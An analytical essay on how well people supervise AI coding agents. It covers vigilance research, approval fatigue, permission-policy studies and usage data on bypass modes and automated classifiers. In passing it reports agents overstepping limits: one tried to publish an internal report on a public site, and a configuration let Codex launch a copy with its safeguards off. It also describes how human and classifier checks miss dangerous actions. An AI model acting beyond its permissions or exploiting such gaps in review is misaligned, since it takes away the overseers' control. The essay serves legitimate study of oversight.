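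Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, studied much rarer targets by analyzing millions of searches in an airport security game in which players looked for 78 kinds of forbidden item. Players found 92 percent of items that appeared in more than 1 percent of searches, but only 27 percent of those that appeared in less than 0.15 percent, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players also had fewer chances to learn what the rarest items looked like, and reviewers of AI work have the same difficulty with a kind of error they have never seen.

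Experts show the effect too. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* reports that breast screening misses 20 to 30 percent of cancers and suggests that radiologists may miss about half of these because cancer is so rare.

Cox (2026) notes in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that when targets are rare, people also raise fewer false alarms and spend less time on images without a target. Both changes are to be expected in people who have learned that most images are harmless. Some of the misses are just hasty answers, since people in a laboratory search caught their own mistakes when they could correct their last response. Giving reviewers a short period to withdraw an approval might therefore prevent some errors with little extra effort, provided the action can wait.

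### Machines with a steady record

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) tested whether people stop watching a machine whose performance never changes. In a simple flight simulation, 24 adults each steered and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored four gauges and corrected malfunctions. Each ten-minute block had 16 malfunctions, and the person had ten seconds to catch any that the software missed.

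In one group, the software's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block for half the group and 9 for the other half. In the other group, it alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block. The average number of misses was the same in both groups. After the fourth block, people in the alternating group caught more than 80 percent of the malfunctions the software missed, while the catch rate in the constant group stayed low. The researchers then switched the software off for the last 20 minutes. The constant group improved but still did worse than the alternating group.

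Parasuraman and colleagues attribute the difference to complacency, an unjustified assumption that the machine is working properly. In this experiment, complacency came from the machine's consistency rather than from high reliability. People whose software always caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in each ten-minute period did about as well as those whose software always caught 9. But even the better software missed two malfunctions every ten minutes, so the experiment cannot show how people behave with a machine that fails once a month.

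Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) report that the difference emerged after about 20 minutes. It did not appear when people had only the gauges to watch, and they caught failures very efficiently in that condition. Complacency may therefore be a bigger problem for a developer who runs three agents while writing code than for someone whose only job is to check one agent's work.

Bailey and Scerbo (2007) tested more realistic levels of reliability in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*. In two studies, people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching its displays for failures. As reliability rose, they trusted the system more and monitored it less well. They also monitored less well as they gained experience and when the displays were harder to interpret. In one part of the research, each person had to detect a single failure over three sessions.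 This design is closer to real work with a reliable machine, but it yields only one hit or miss per person.

Other experiments have found no such effect of reliability. When 96 people monitored several displays that were 70, 85 or 95 percent reliable, they detected about the same share of failures at each level, though a smaller share when their workload was heavier. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, an experiment with 16 volunteers at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, found no link between a machine's reliability and how much people's minds wandered. An experiment that small could easily have missed a weak link, but the result fits the view that complacency and wandering attention are separate problems.

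How much of the job a machine does also affects the people who supervise it. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* summarizes a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which found that with more automation, people had less work and routine performance improved. But they understood the situation less well and performed worse when the automation failed and they had to take over.

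A good record can also make it harder to notice that a machine has become less reliable. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* analyzes a 2026 experiment in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. The aid's reliability started at 75 or 90 percent, then stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 points without warning. When the drop was small, people were less likely to report a failure if the aid had started at 90 percent, even though a fall from 90 to 85 percent increases errors by half and a fall from 75 to 70 increases them by only a fifth. This makes human review less useful for alerting a firm when its AI gets worse.

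### Less effort with better AI

People may check a reliable machine less because checking rarely turns up an error. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes models in which people look at information more often if it is valuable and less often if it takes effort to get. On this view, a low catch rate can be sensible when errors are rare, as in Lijo's calculation of how long to spend on a check.

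Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, develops a model in which people check a better AI less and make worse decisions as a result. Suppose a recruiter can always get a decision right with some effort, but makes that effort only if the risk of an error is above 10 percent. If an AI is 85 percent sure that a candidate is qualified, the recruiter investigates and makes no mistake. If a better AI is 92 percent sure, the recruiter accepts its answer and is wrong 8 percent of the time. The model exaggerates the danger by assuming that effort always leads to the right answer.

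To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each, judging whether each candidate's mathematical ability was above a threshold. Dell'Acqua could check their answers against the candidates' scores on an international skills test. Each recruiter had either no AI or one that was right about 75 percent, about 85 percent or 100 percent of the time. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was, and all of them could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. They assessed the first four applications without AI and the next eight with their assigned AI, if any, and received feedback on all 12 answers. The last 32 applications, for which they received no feedback, were the main test.

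Recruiters with the 85 percent AI followed its advice more often and spent less time on each application than those with the 75 percent AI. It is less clear whether they also made worse decisions. The two groups' shares of correct decisions did not differ to a statistically significant degree, but the recruiters with the weaker AI did significantly better on a ten-point score that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it.

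Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, estimates the share of correct decisions from Dell'Acqua's regression results:

| Help from AI | AI's accuracy alone | Recruiters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 75.4% |
| Better AI | 85% | 74.4% |

The recruiters barely improved on the weaker AI's results and made the better AI's results much worse. An employer who cared only about correct decisions should have used the better AI without them. On these figures, the recruiters with the better AI did badly because they overruled it too often, not because they trusted it too much. Dell'Acqua nevertheless concludes that a less accurate AI may sometimes be the better choice because it keeps people engaged. More experienced recruiters did better than others with the weaker AI and worse with the stronger ones, apparently because they relied more on their own judgment.

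Recruiters with any of the AIs did better on average than those without one, but some retellings get this wrong. Collins quotes Ethan Mollick's claim in *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with poor AI or none. Collins also points out that the instructions described the better AI more favorably, so the wording may have influenced the recruiters as much as the accuracy figure did. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate but is more confident about the difference in time and effort.

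### Habituation to warnings

Even someone who starts the day attentive and willing to make an effort may ignore a warning they have already dismissed a hundred times. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt analyzed more than 25 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome showed users, an unusually large record of how people respond to warnings. A user who "clicked through" ignored the warning and went on to the site.

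| Warning | Share of warnings that users clicked through |
|---|---|
| Firefox, malware and phishing | about 10% |
| Chrome, malware and phishing | about 25% |
| Firefox, SSL (a possibly insecure connection) | about 33% |
| Chrome, SSL | 70.2% |

Akhawe and Felt conclude that warnings can work, since users heeded most warnings of three of the four kinds. WeLiveSecurity's *Warning fatigue means browser users ignore up to 70 of security alerts* (2013) quotes their two possible explanations for why users ignored Chrome's SSL warning so often. Either users were ignoring valid warnings, or Chrome was showing so many invalid ones that users grew tired of them.

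The totals don't show whether people clicked through warnings because of habituation or good judgment. Someone who clicks through a false warning about a familiar site has made the right decision, even with little thought. In *Your Reputation Precedes You*, Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues found that users consistently heeded Chrome's malware warnings about sites they had not visited before, which suggests that people were not dismissing every warning automatically. Stronger evidence of habituation would come from showing the same people the same warning many times and measuring how their response changed.

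The design of a warning also affects whether people follow it. Google later redesigned Chrome's SSL warning so that the safe choice stood out, and the share of users who followed its advice rose from 37 to 62 percent. Such a redesign costs almost nothing per warning. Akhawe and Felt also recommend showing fewer warnings, according to CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue*. For an AI agent, that would mean asking for approval less often, which saves the reviewer's time but requires some other way to decide which actions are safe.

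### Remedies and what they cost

Shorter watches only partly prevent attention from fading. At least half of the vigilance decrement comes in the first 15 minutes, so if reviewers swap with a colleague every half hour, most of the decline will already have happened by the end of each turn. If each handover takes three minutes, handovers also use a tenth of the paid time.

Employers can also vary the work by having reviewers do some of it by hand. In another experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues had people alternate between ten-minute periods of manual and automated control. They found no lasting loss of performance when people returned to manual control. But while a task was automated, people noticed only 25 to 50 percent of the small irregularities in how the software did it. Each group had only six people, and the experiment did not compare this schedule with continuous automation. Manual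 work may preserve skills that reviewers need, but the employer must pay the full cost of doing it without AI.

Rewards and accountability give reviewers a reason to look harder. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the targets carried unequal rather than equal rewards, but rarity still affected performance more than reward did. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment put in less time when they had the better AI, even though they could earn a bonus for accuracy. Holding reviewers responsible for missed errors may work better than a small bonus, but it could lead them to refuse more harmless actions to protect themselves.

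*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven methods Wolfe and colleagues tried to help people find rare targets. Forcing people to answer more slowly did not help, nor did having two people search together, which doubles the labor. The only method that worked was inserting short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, between longer periods of rare targets without feedback. It also produced more false alarms, which would cause unnecessary investigations and delays for an employer.

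Airport X-ray systems use a related method, inserting images of weapons into pictures of real bags so that screeners see threats more often and supervisors learn how many the screeners miss. A firm could plant known errors among an AI agent's requests in the same way, as long as approving one had no effect. With one planted error for every 20 real actions and a $4 review, this would add 20 cents to the cost of reviewing each real action. If the agent got one real action in 1,000 wrong, the reviewer would see an error in about 5 percent of cases instead of 0.1 percent.

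Planted errors also let the firm measure the catch rate. After 2,000 real actions, it would have results for 100 planted errors, enough to estimate a catch rate of around 80 percent to within about 8 percentage points. Waiting for 100 real errors would take about 100,000 actions, and the firm would need some other way to find the errors the reviewer missed.

The estimate is useful only if the planted errors resemble the real ones. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people missed more targets of whichever kind was rarer, even when the total number of targets stayed the same. This suggests that adding unimportant targets is a poor way to help people find important ones. A reviewer who has had plenty of practice with planted spelling mistakes could still approve a message that sends customer records to the wrong company.

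## Experiments on people approving what AI agents do

Approving an agent's actions is harder than watching a gauge, because the reviewer must work out what an unfamiliar command would do and whether it fits the task. Anthropic published a large experiment on this kind of review in August 2026, when it made automated approval the default in Claude Code. The 13.6 percent catch rate in the break-even examples comes from that experiment.

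### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen had changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic also gave these commands to the AI reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode.

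The testers refused 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, and auto mode blocked 89 percent. Anthropic's totals and head-to-head figures give the full comparison:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The software developer Simon Willison noted that auto mode still let 11 percent of the commands through. Testers refused only 6 of those 116 commands, so adding a human check after auto mode would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

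Suppose one command in 10,000 is dangerous and would cost $1 million. A reviewer as good as these testers prevents an average of $13.60 in losses per command when working alone, but only 57 cents after auto mode has blocked what it can. A firm that adopts a good automated check therefore has much less reason to pay for human review, even when errors are very expensive.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and built the check that it compared with the testers. If the planted commands were of the kind that auto mode is designed to block, the 89 percent figure overstates its reliability. The comparison also leaves out wrongful refusals, so a check that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent.

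The testers had less reason to be careful than most developers do, because the code was not theirs and a wrong approval had no consequences for them. But even developers who stopped the commands four times as often would have stopped only 54 percent of them. Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode. This agrees with the experiment, but the difference could also arise if users chose different modes for different kinds of work.

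The average is accurate to within about 2 percentage points for these testers and commands. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the experiment cannot show whether some people are consistently good reviewers whom a firm could hire.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That advice makes sense if people review requests much better when they are few and obviously important, which the experiment did not test. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners who use agents. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 76.6 percent said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than other requests. But only 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully in general, and a third said they had become less careful over time.

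### Too many requests

Anthropic's testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, the tendency to approve without reading after many harmless requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) gave this tendency as a reason for building the automated check. However, the early and late figures come from different people, and testers who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 requests.

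Fatigue explains only a small part of the failures, since testers approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Showing testers fewer requests of the same kind would probably have resulted in a catch rate of about 17 percent at best.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* assumes a much better reviewer. It is a mathematical model and tested no people. The reviewer makes no mistakes on the first C requests, and then

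reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (requests reviewed − C),

down to a minimum of 20 percent. An automated guard scores 125 coding actions for risk and sends those above a cutoff to the reviewer. A high cutoff lets dangerous actions run without review, while a low one tires the reviewer.

| Requests before fatigue starts (C) | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
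|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

As the paper acknowledges, its finding that less review can be safer follows from the reviewer fatigue it assumes. The percentages also depend on an unusual set of actions, since the author judged 83 of the 125 too risky to run without approval. Nearly all requests in ordinary coding are harmless, so the best share to review there could be very different. If reviewers start at 17 percent, as Anthropic's testers did, protecting their attention achieves much less than it does in the model.

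People may approve more and inspect less because of habituation or justified trust, as well as fatigue. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), reviewers of code written by AI agents approved more of it over time while leaving 28 percent fewer comments. The paper favors habituation as the explanation, arguing that reviewers who had learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting as closely. That argument is weak, because checking a better AI less is sensible in Lijo's model. Planted errors would help distinguish habituation from justified trust, and *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends testing reviewers with them.

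### Requests that do not show their consequences

Even an attentive reviewer cannot judge a request that leaves out the important facts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about how agents handled files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompts had shown commands without their effects on files. For example, a request to run a short setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

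The fact a reviewer is missing may also come from an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a report and later asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and file name both look right, so the reviewer can recognize the problem only by knowing what went into the file.

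Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

| What the display showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
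| Exact details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of reorganizing it is uncertain. After adjustment, unsafe approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower with the reorganized display than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the violation depended on how several steps were connected, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each display.

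These volunteers caught a far higher share of unsafe requests than Anthropic's testers did, probably in part because half of the requests shown to the volunteers were unsafe. The differences between displays are therefore more informative than the catch rates, but they are still rough because each display had only 20 unpaid volunteers and the analysis was not preregistered.

Better displays also cost more to use. If a reviewer earns $60 an hour, the consequence display adds 28 cents of review time per request compared with the short description. It also leads to more wrongful refusals, which add another 29 cents per request if each wrongful refusal costs $5. If one request in 1,000 is unsafe, the consequence display saves money overall when an unsafe action costs more than about $1,900. That threshold would be higher if people caught a smaller share of unsafe requests when they are this rare.

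A clearer display can make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned a web-browsing agent's display to list the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With the new display, twelve people found errors faster, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident that the agent was right when they missed an error. In an earlier test, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy, but faster decisions and greater confidence are poor substitutes for measuring accuracy.

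Asking users to approve larger units of work may help, since Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of individual requests. However, they may reject many plans over matters of taste, so the difference does not show that they catch more dangerous actions when reviewing plans. Salerno and colleagues report that the 48 participants in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) preferred confirming an agent's work at points during a task rather than only at the end.

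### Rules that users write in advance

Users could also avoid repeated requests by deciding in advance what an agent may do. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a preregistered study of 113 people without software backgrounds. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and other errands. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other 7 were overreach, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

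One group of users approved or refused each action. In a second group, an AI model allowed 8 actions and referred the other 10, including all 7 cases of overreach, to the user. In a third, users set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Automated review first | Users' own rules |
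|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the user was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment, the users' own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than having users approve each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1 points). The rules differed from automated review by 14.5 points, but this difference was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The time saved compared with approving each action was not reliable either, though it could add up over many days because users write the rules only once.

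The rules did little because users set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which postponed the decision. Users approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under the rules when the assistant asked. A rule of "never" for private information would have blocked two cases of overreach without stopping any necessary action, yet only 10 of the 35 users chose it. Most of the others chose "ask", and 17 of the 23 who were asked about reading private messages agreed.

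Yan's data do not show why people with rules approved more. Those who most objected to an action may have chosen "never" and so received no request, leaving more willing people to answer. This could only be part of the explanation, because the group with rules as a whole also blocked less. Some approvals were probably not mistakes. Among people asked to approve every action, 88 percent let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to. Excluding that action, the approval rates were still 32 percent in this group and 61 percent in the group with rules.

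Automated review reduced the number of requests from 18 to 10 without making people stricter. The model referred every case of overreach to users, and they approved nearly half. Unlike this model, Anthropic's auto mode can block an action itself. People in all three of Yan's groups reported a high degree of control, so a firm cannot rely on users' sense of control to tell whether their approvals protect anything.

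### Reviewers who lack the knowledge to judge

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested reviewers who had few decisions to make and all the information they needed. Thirty-six programmers each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied tests in two, and passed the tests but violated a requirement in the other two. The participants could read the requirements, inspect the code and run it on their own examples. They were warned in the instructions that the tests did not cover everything.

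The programmers fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39 percent. Beginners fixed 16.7 percent, intermediate programmers 39.1 percent and advanced programmers 57.1 percent. The programmers rated their own skill, and only six were beginners and seven advanced, so the exact rates are uncertain. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. At these rates, a firm could pay an advanced reviewer 3.4 times as much per review as a beginner and spend the same amount per error caught.

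Effort mattered as well as knowledge. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although some of the extra time went into the repair. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, so asking reviewers to escalate the cases they felt unsure about would have caught few of these errors.

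Participants fixed 28 percent of hidden defects in the first three tasks and 51 percent in the last three. Seeing how their first solutions performed between the two rounds may have helped, as may practice. A recent failure seemed to make people look harder, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task in which the code had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, but if the effect is real, reviewers will become less watchful as agents become more reliable, because they will see fewer failures.

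## Usage records showing how often approval steps are removed

Companies that sell coding agents can see which permission settings people use in real work. Most of the published figures come from Anthropic, which gains commercially if people conclude that manual approval works badly.

### Approvals and interruptions as users gain experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20 percent of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40 percent.

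Anthropic attributes the rise to steadily growing trust, and partly to users changing a default that did not suit them. Selection may also explain some of it, because the heaviest users may have preferred auto-approve from the start. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the study came out five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day or more. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always auto-approve and 80 never do. If 15 of the 20 and 20 of the 80 reach 750 sessions, the share who auto-approve rises from 20 to 43 percent without anyone changing their habits.

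Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. A turn is the agent's work from a user's message until it next stops. People with around 10 sessions interrupted 5 percent of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9 percent. Anthropic concludes that these more experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching and intervening. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 57 percent of the 203 developers surveyed said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed.

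The extra interruptions are too few to replace a check on each action. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, reports an average of around 10 actions per user message. At that rate, interrupting 9 percent of turns amounts to about one interruption per 110 actions. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so a harmful command could easily finish before anyone noticed it.

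Most interruptions also seem to be about steering the work. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent), or because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). Wu and colleagues found that 65 percent of the developers they surveyed intervened when the agent misunderstood the task, but only 34 percent did so when it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

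Anthropic estimates that users make about 70 percent of the planning decisions in a session, such as what to build, but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Control over planning protects users against an agent that pursues the wrong goal, but less against one that chooses a harmful way to reach the right goal. In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but an automated check stopped it.

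### Approval steps that check very little

Claude Code users approved 93 percent of permission requests according to Anthropic's March 2026 figures, and 97 percent according to its August announcement. Anthropic suggests that many users click through reflexively. The approval rate is weak evidence for that, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all were harmless. OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex approved 713 of the 720 requests (99 percent) in the snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues. The experiment in which testers approved most of the planted dangerous commands is much better evidence of careless approval.

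Settings files are more informative than approval rates, because a user who writes an allow-rule has deliberately removed a check. As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting it run certain shell commands without asking, according to Anthropic. The share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

Some of these rules are narrow, such as permission to run a project's tests. But Anthropic reports that 5 percent of users allow every shell command and another 43 percent allow any command that starts a program such as Python. The second permission is nearly as broad as the first, since a Python script can delete files or send data anywhere. These percentages may cover all users or only those who wrote rules. If they cover only those who wrote rules, about 24 percent of all users have a very broad rule.

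Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed all commands beginning with "python" to run without approval. One configuration file let Codex start a copy of itself that had its safeguards turned off.

Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began in bypass mode, which skips almost all permission requests. It also reports that 62 percent of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, but that figure combines people who stopped requests for one harmless command with people who stopped almost all of them.

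Even when the approval step stays on, users may not read the requests. Of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues, 64 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, including 36 percent for internet access and connected tools and 21 percent for reading passwords and other sensitive files. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy did not compensate by reviewing requests more closely. They reviewed them less closely in 48 of 77 comparisons, and they did not use significantly more safeguards in any of 110 comparisons. The data are self-reported, and the sample does not represent developers in general. The researchers also discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because respondents had finished too quickly.

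### How an automated check became the default

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 for people who would otherwise bypass approval. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team subscriptions on August 14, as Hall (2026), in *PSA*, reported. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes the order in which Claude Code evaluates an action, apart from some exceptions:

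1. It applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a person's approval. Auto mode ignores very broad allow-rules.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit those in the working folder.
3. It sends almost everything else, such as other shell commands and network requests, to a second AI model called the classifier.

The classifier blocks actions such as sending sensitive data outside, changing live systems and permanently destroying files that existed before the session. It reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to approve an action.

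Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. A fast filter wrongly flagged 8.5 percent of harmless actions. A slower model then rechecked the flagged actions, reducing false alarms to 0.4 percent but also clearing some dangerous actions. In 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped its instructions, the share of misses rose from 6.6 to 17 percent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent.

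In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, asking the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorize it to overwrite the project's history.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually receives the reason and looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the pending action. If nobody is present to approve it, the action does not run and the agent continues with other work.

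Besides removing approval requests, auto mode, the new default, reduces human involvement by encouraging Claude to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions. In its February study, Anthropic called such stops an important kind of oversight. Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

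At first, auto mode stayed optional for Enterprise customers and for people who used Claude through the API (Anthropic's interface for software developers) or a cloud provider. Anthropic wanted administrators to have time to review the change. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

By late November, auto mode was the default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan and provider, according to Anthropic's documentation, except for organizations that Anthropic has configured for HIPAA, the American health privacy law. Automated runs without a user also start in Manual mode, where Claude Code blocks any action that needs approval unless someone has allowed it in advance.

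Whether auto mode weakens or strengthens control depends on what a user did before:

| Earlier habit | Effect of switching to auto mode |
|---|---|
| Approving each action | An AI check replaces most human review |
| Broad allow-rules | An AI check covers commands that nobody was checking |
| Bypassing approval | An AI check covers most actions that nobody was checking |

The new default applied automatically to people who had never changed their starting mode, most of whom were presumably still approving actions by hand. People who had already chosen another mode kept it unless they agreed to switch, so those who had made bypass mode their default got the extra protection only if they switched.

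### Codex, Cursor and Copilot

OpenAI and Cursor, which sells a coding agent of the same name, made similar changes within a few months. In the snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, OpenAI's automated reviewer refused seven requests. Codex found a safer alternative for four and asked the user about the other three. By April 2026, sessions with automated review accounted for most of the text that Codex's desktop app processed inside OpenAI.

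In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak of Cursor report that an automated reviewer blocks about 4 percent of the actions it examines and that about 7 percent of chats are interrupted at least once. Auto-review is the default for new users.

Such figures partly reflect how the products are designed. In *Run mode not respected*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user complained that the approval prompt had a pre-ticked box that switched users to automated review if they approved a command without unticking it. Cursor confirmed this in a reply and accepted that the design did not make consent clear enough. Claude Code's prompts for shell commands also offer to switch to auto mode, but the user has to select that option. A count of people who use automated review therefore includes some who never chose to have less control.

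Amplifying's *Coding Agents* reports on a later check, human review of agent-written changes. In a sample of 230 changes that projects had accepted, a person had reviewed 78.3 percent of those by GitHub's Copilot, compared with 38.7 percent of Codex's and 33.3 percent of Claude Code's.

### Gradual trends and sudden changes

Anthropic found that between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the length exceeded by only one turn in 1,000 rose smoothly across model releases, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. If all users stopped approving actions once agents passed the same level of reliability, some releases of better models should have caused a sudden increase in turn length. Anthropic infers that its models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them.

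A trend can be smooth even if each user has a sharp threshold, as long as users switch at different times, like the firms in the earlier example. The auto-approve curve would rise gradually even if each person went from manually approving every action to manually approving none in a single day.

The length of the longest turns is also an imperfect measure of delegation, because it depends on how fast the model works and what people ask it to do, and it reflects very few users. The median turn stayed between 40 and 55 seconds. After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter while the number of users doubled. Anthropic suspects that the new users and people returning from holiday projects to ordinary work explain part of the decline.

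Usage data from Anthropic's staff provide some evidence that people intervene less when an agent improves. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The employees may also have learned to give better instructions, which would have contributed to both changes.

The clearest sudden change came when the supplier, Anthropic, changed Claude's default. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reported in August 2026 that Claude worked nine times as long between interruptions as it had under the previous default. Anthropic justified the new default mainly on the grounds that its classifier caught more dangerous commands than people did. It did not need to show that the agent had passed the reliability threshold for working without any check. Human approval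 can therefore disappear while an agent still makes far too many errors to go unchecked, provided that a cheaper reviewer performs better than people do.

### Output and harm under automated review

Anthropic reports that among its Team and Enterprise customers, people who use auto mode ship about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed code changes). If auto mode caused the whole difference, manual approval had been reducing these developers' output by a fifth, and employers would be under strong pressure to drop it. But people who chose auto mode may already have been more productive or had work that suited long runs, and the number of pull requests does not measure their usefulness.

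The comparison of harm in real sessions has a similar problem. The rates of 6.3 percent with manual approval and 2.4 percent with auto mode cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. If the systems flagged auto mode sessions three times as often as manual ones, auto mode would have the higher overall rate of harmful sessions, because 3 × 2.4 is greater than 6.3. Anthropic does not say how often its systems flagged each kind.

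Anthropic also commissioned a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. Willison has asked for more independent confirmation. The result is also weak evidence of how much the classifier contributes, since only 0.09 percent of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode.

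### Reports of damaged files

Public complaints give some idea of what happens when these arrangements fail. The 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* date from February 2024 to March 2026. They cover Claude Code (97 reports), Codex (61), Cursor (37), Gemini (32), Copilot (28) and eight other tools (35). Only 158 describe confirmed harm, while the rest describe possible attacks or weaknesses. Popular tools attract more reports, so the counts do not measure which tools are safer.

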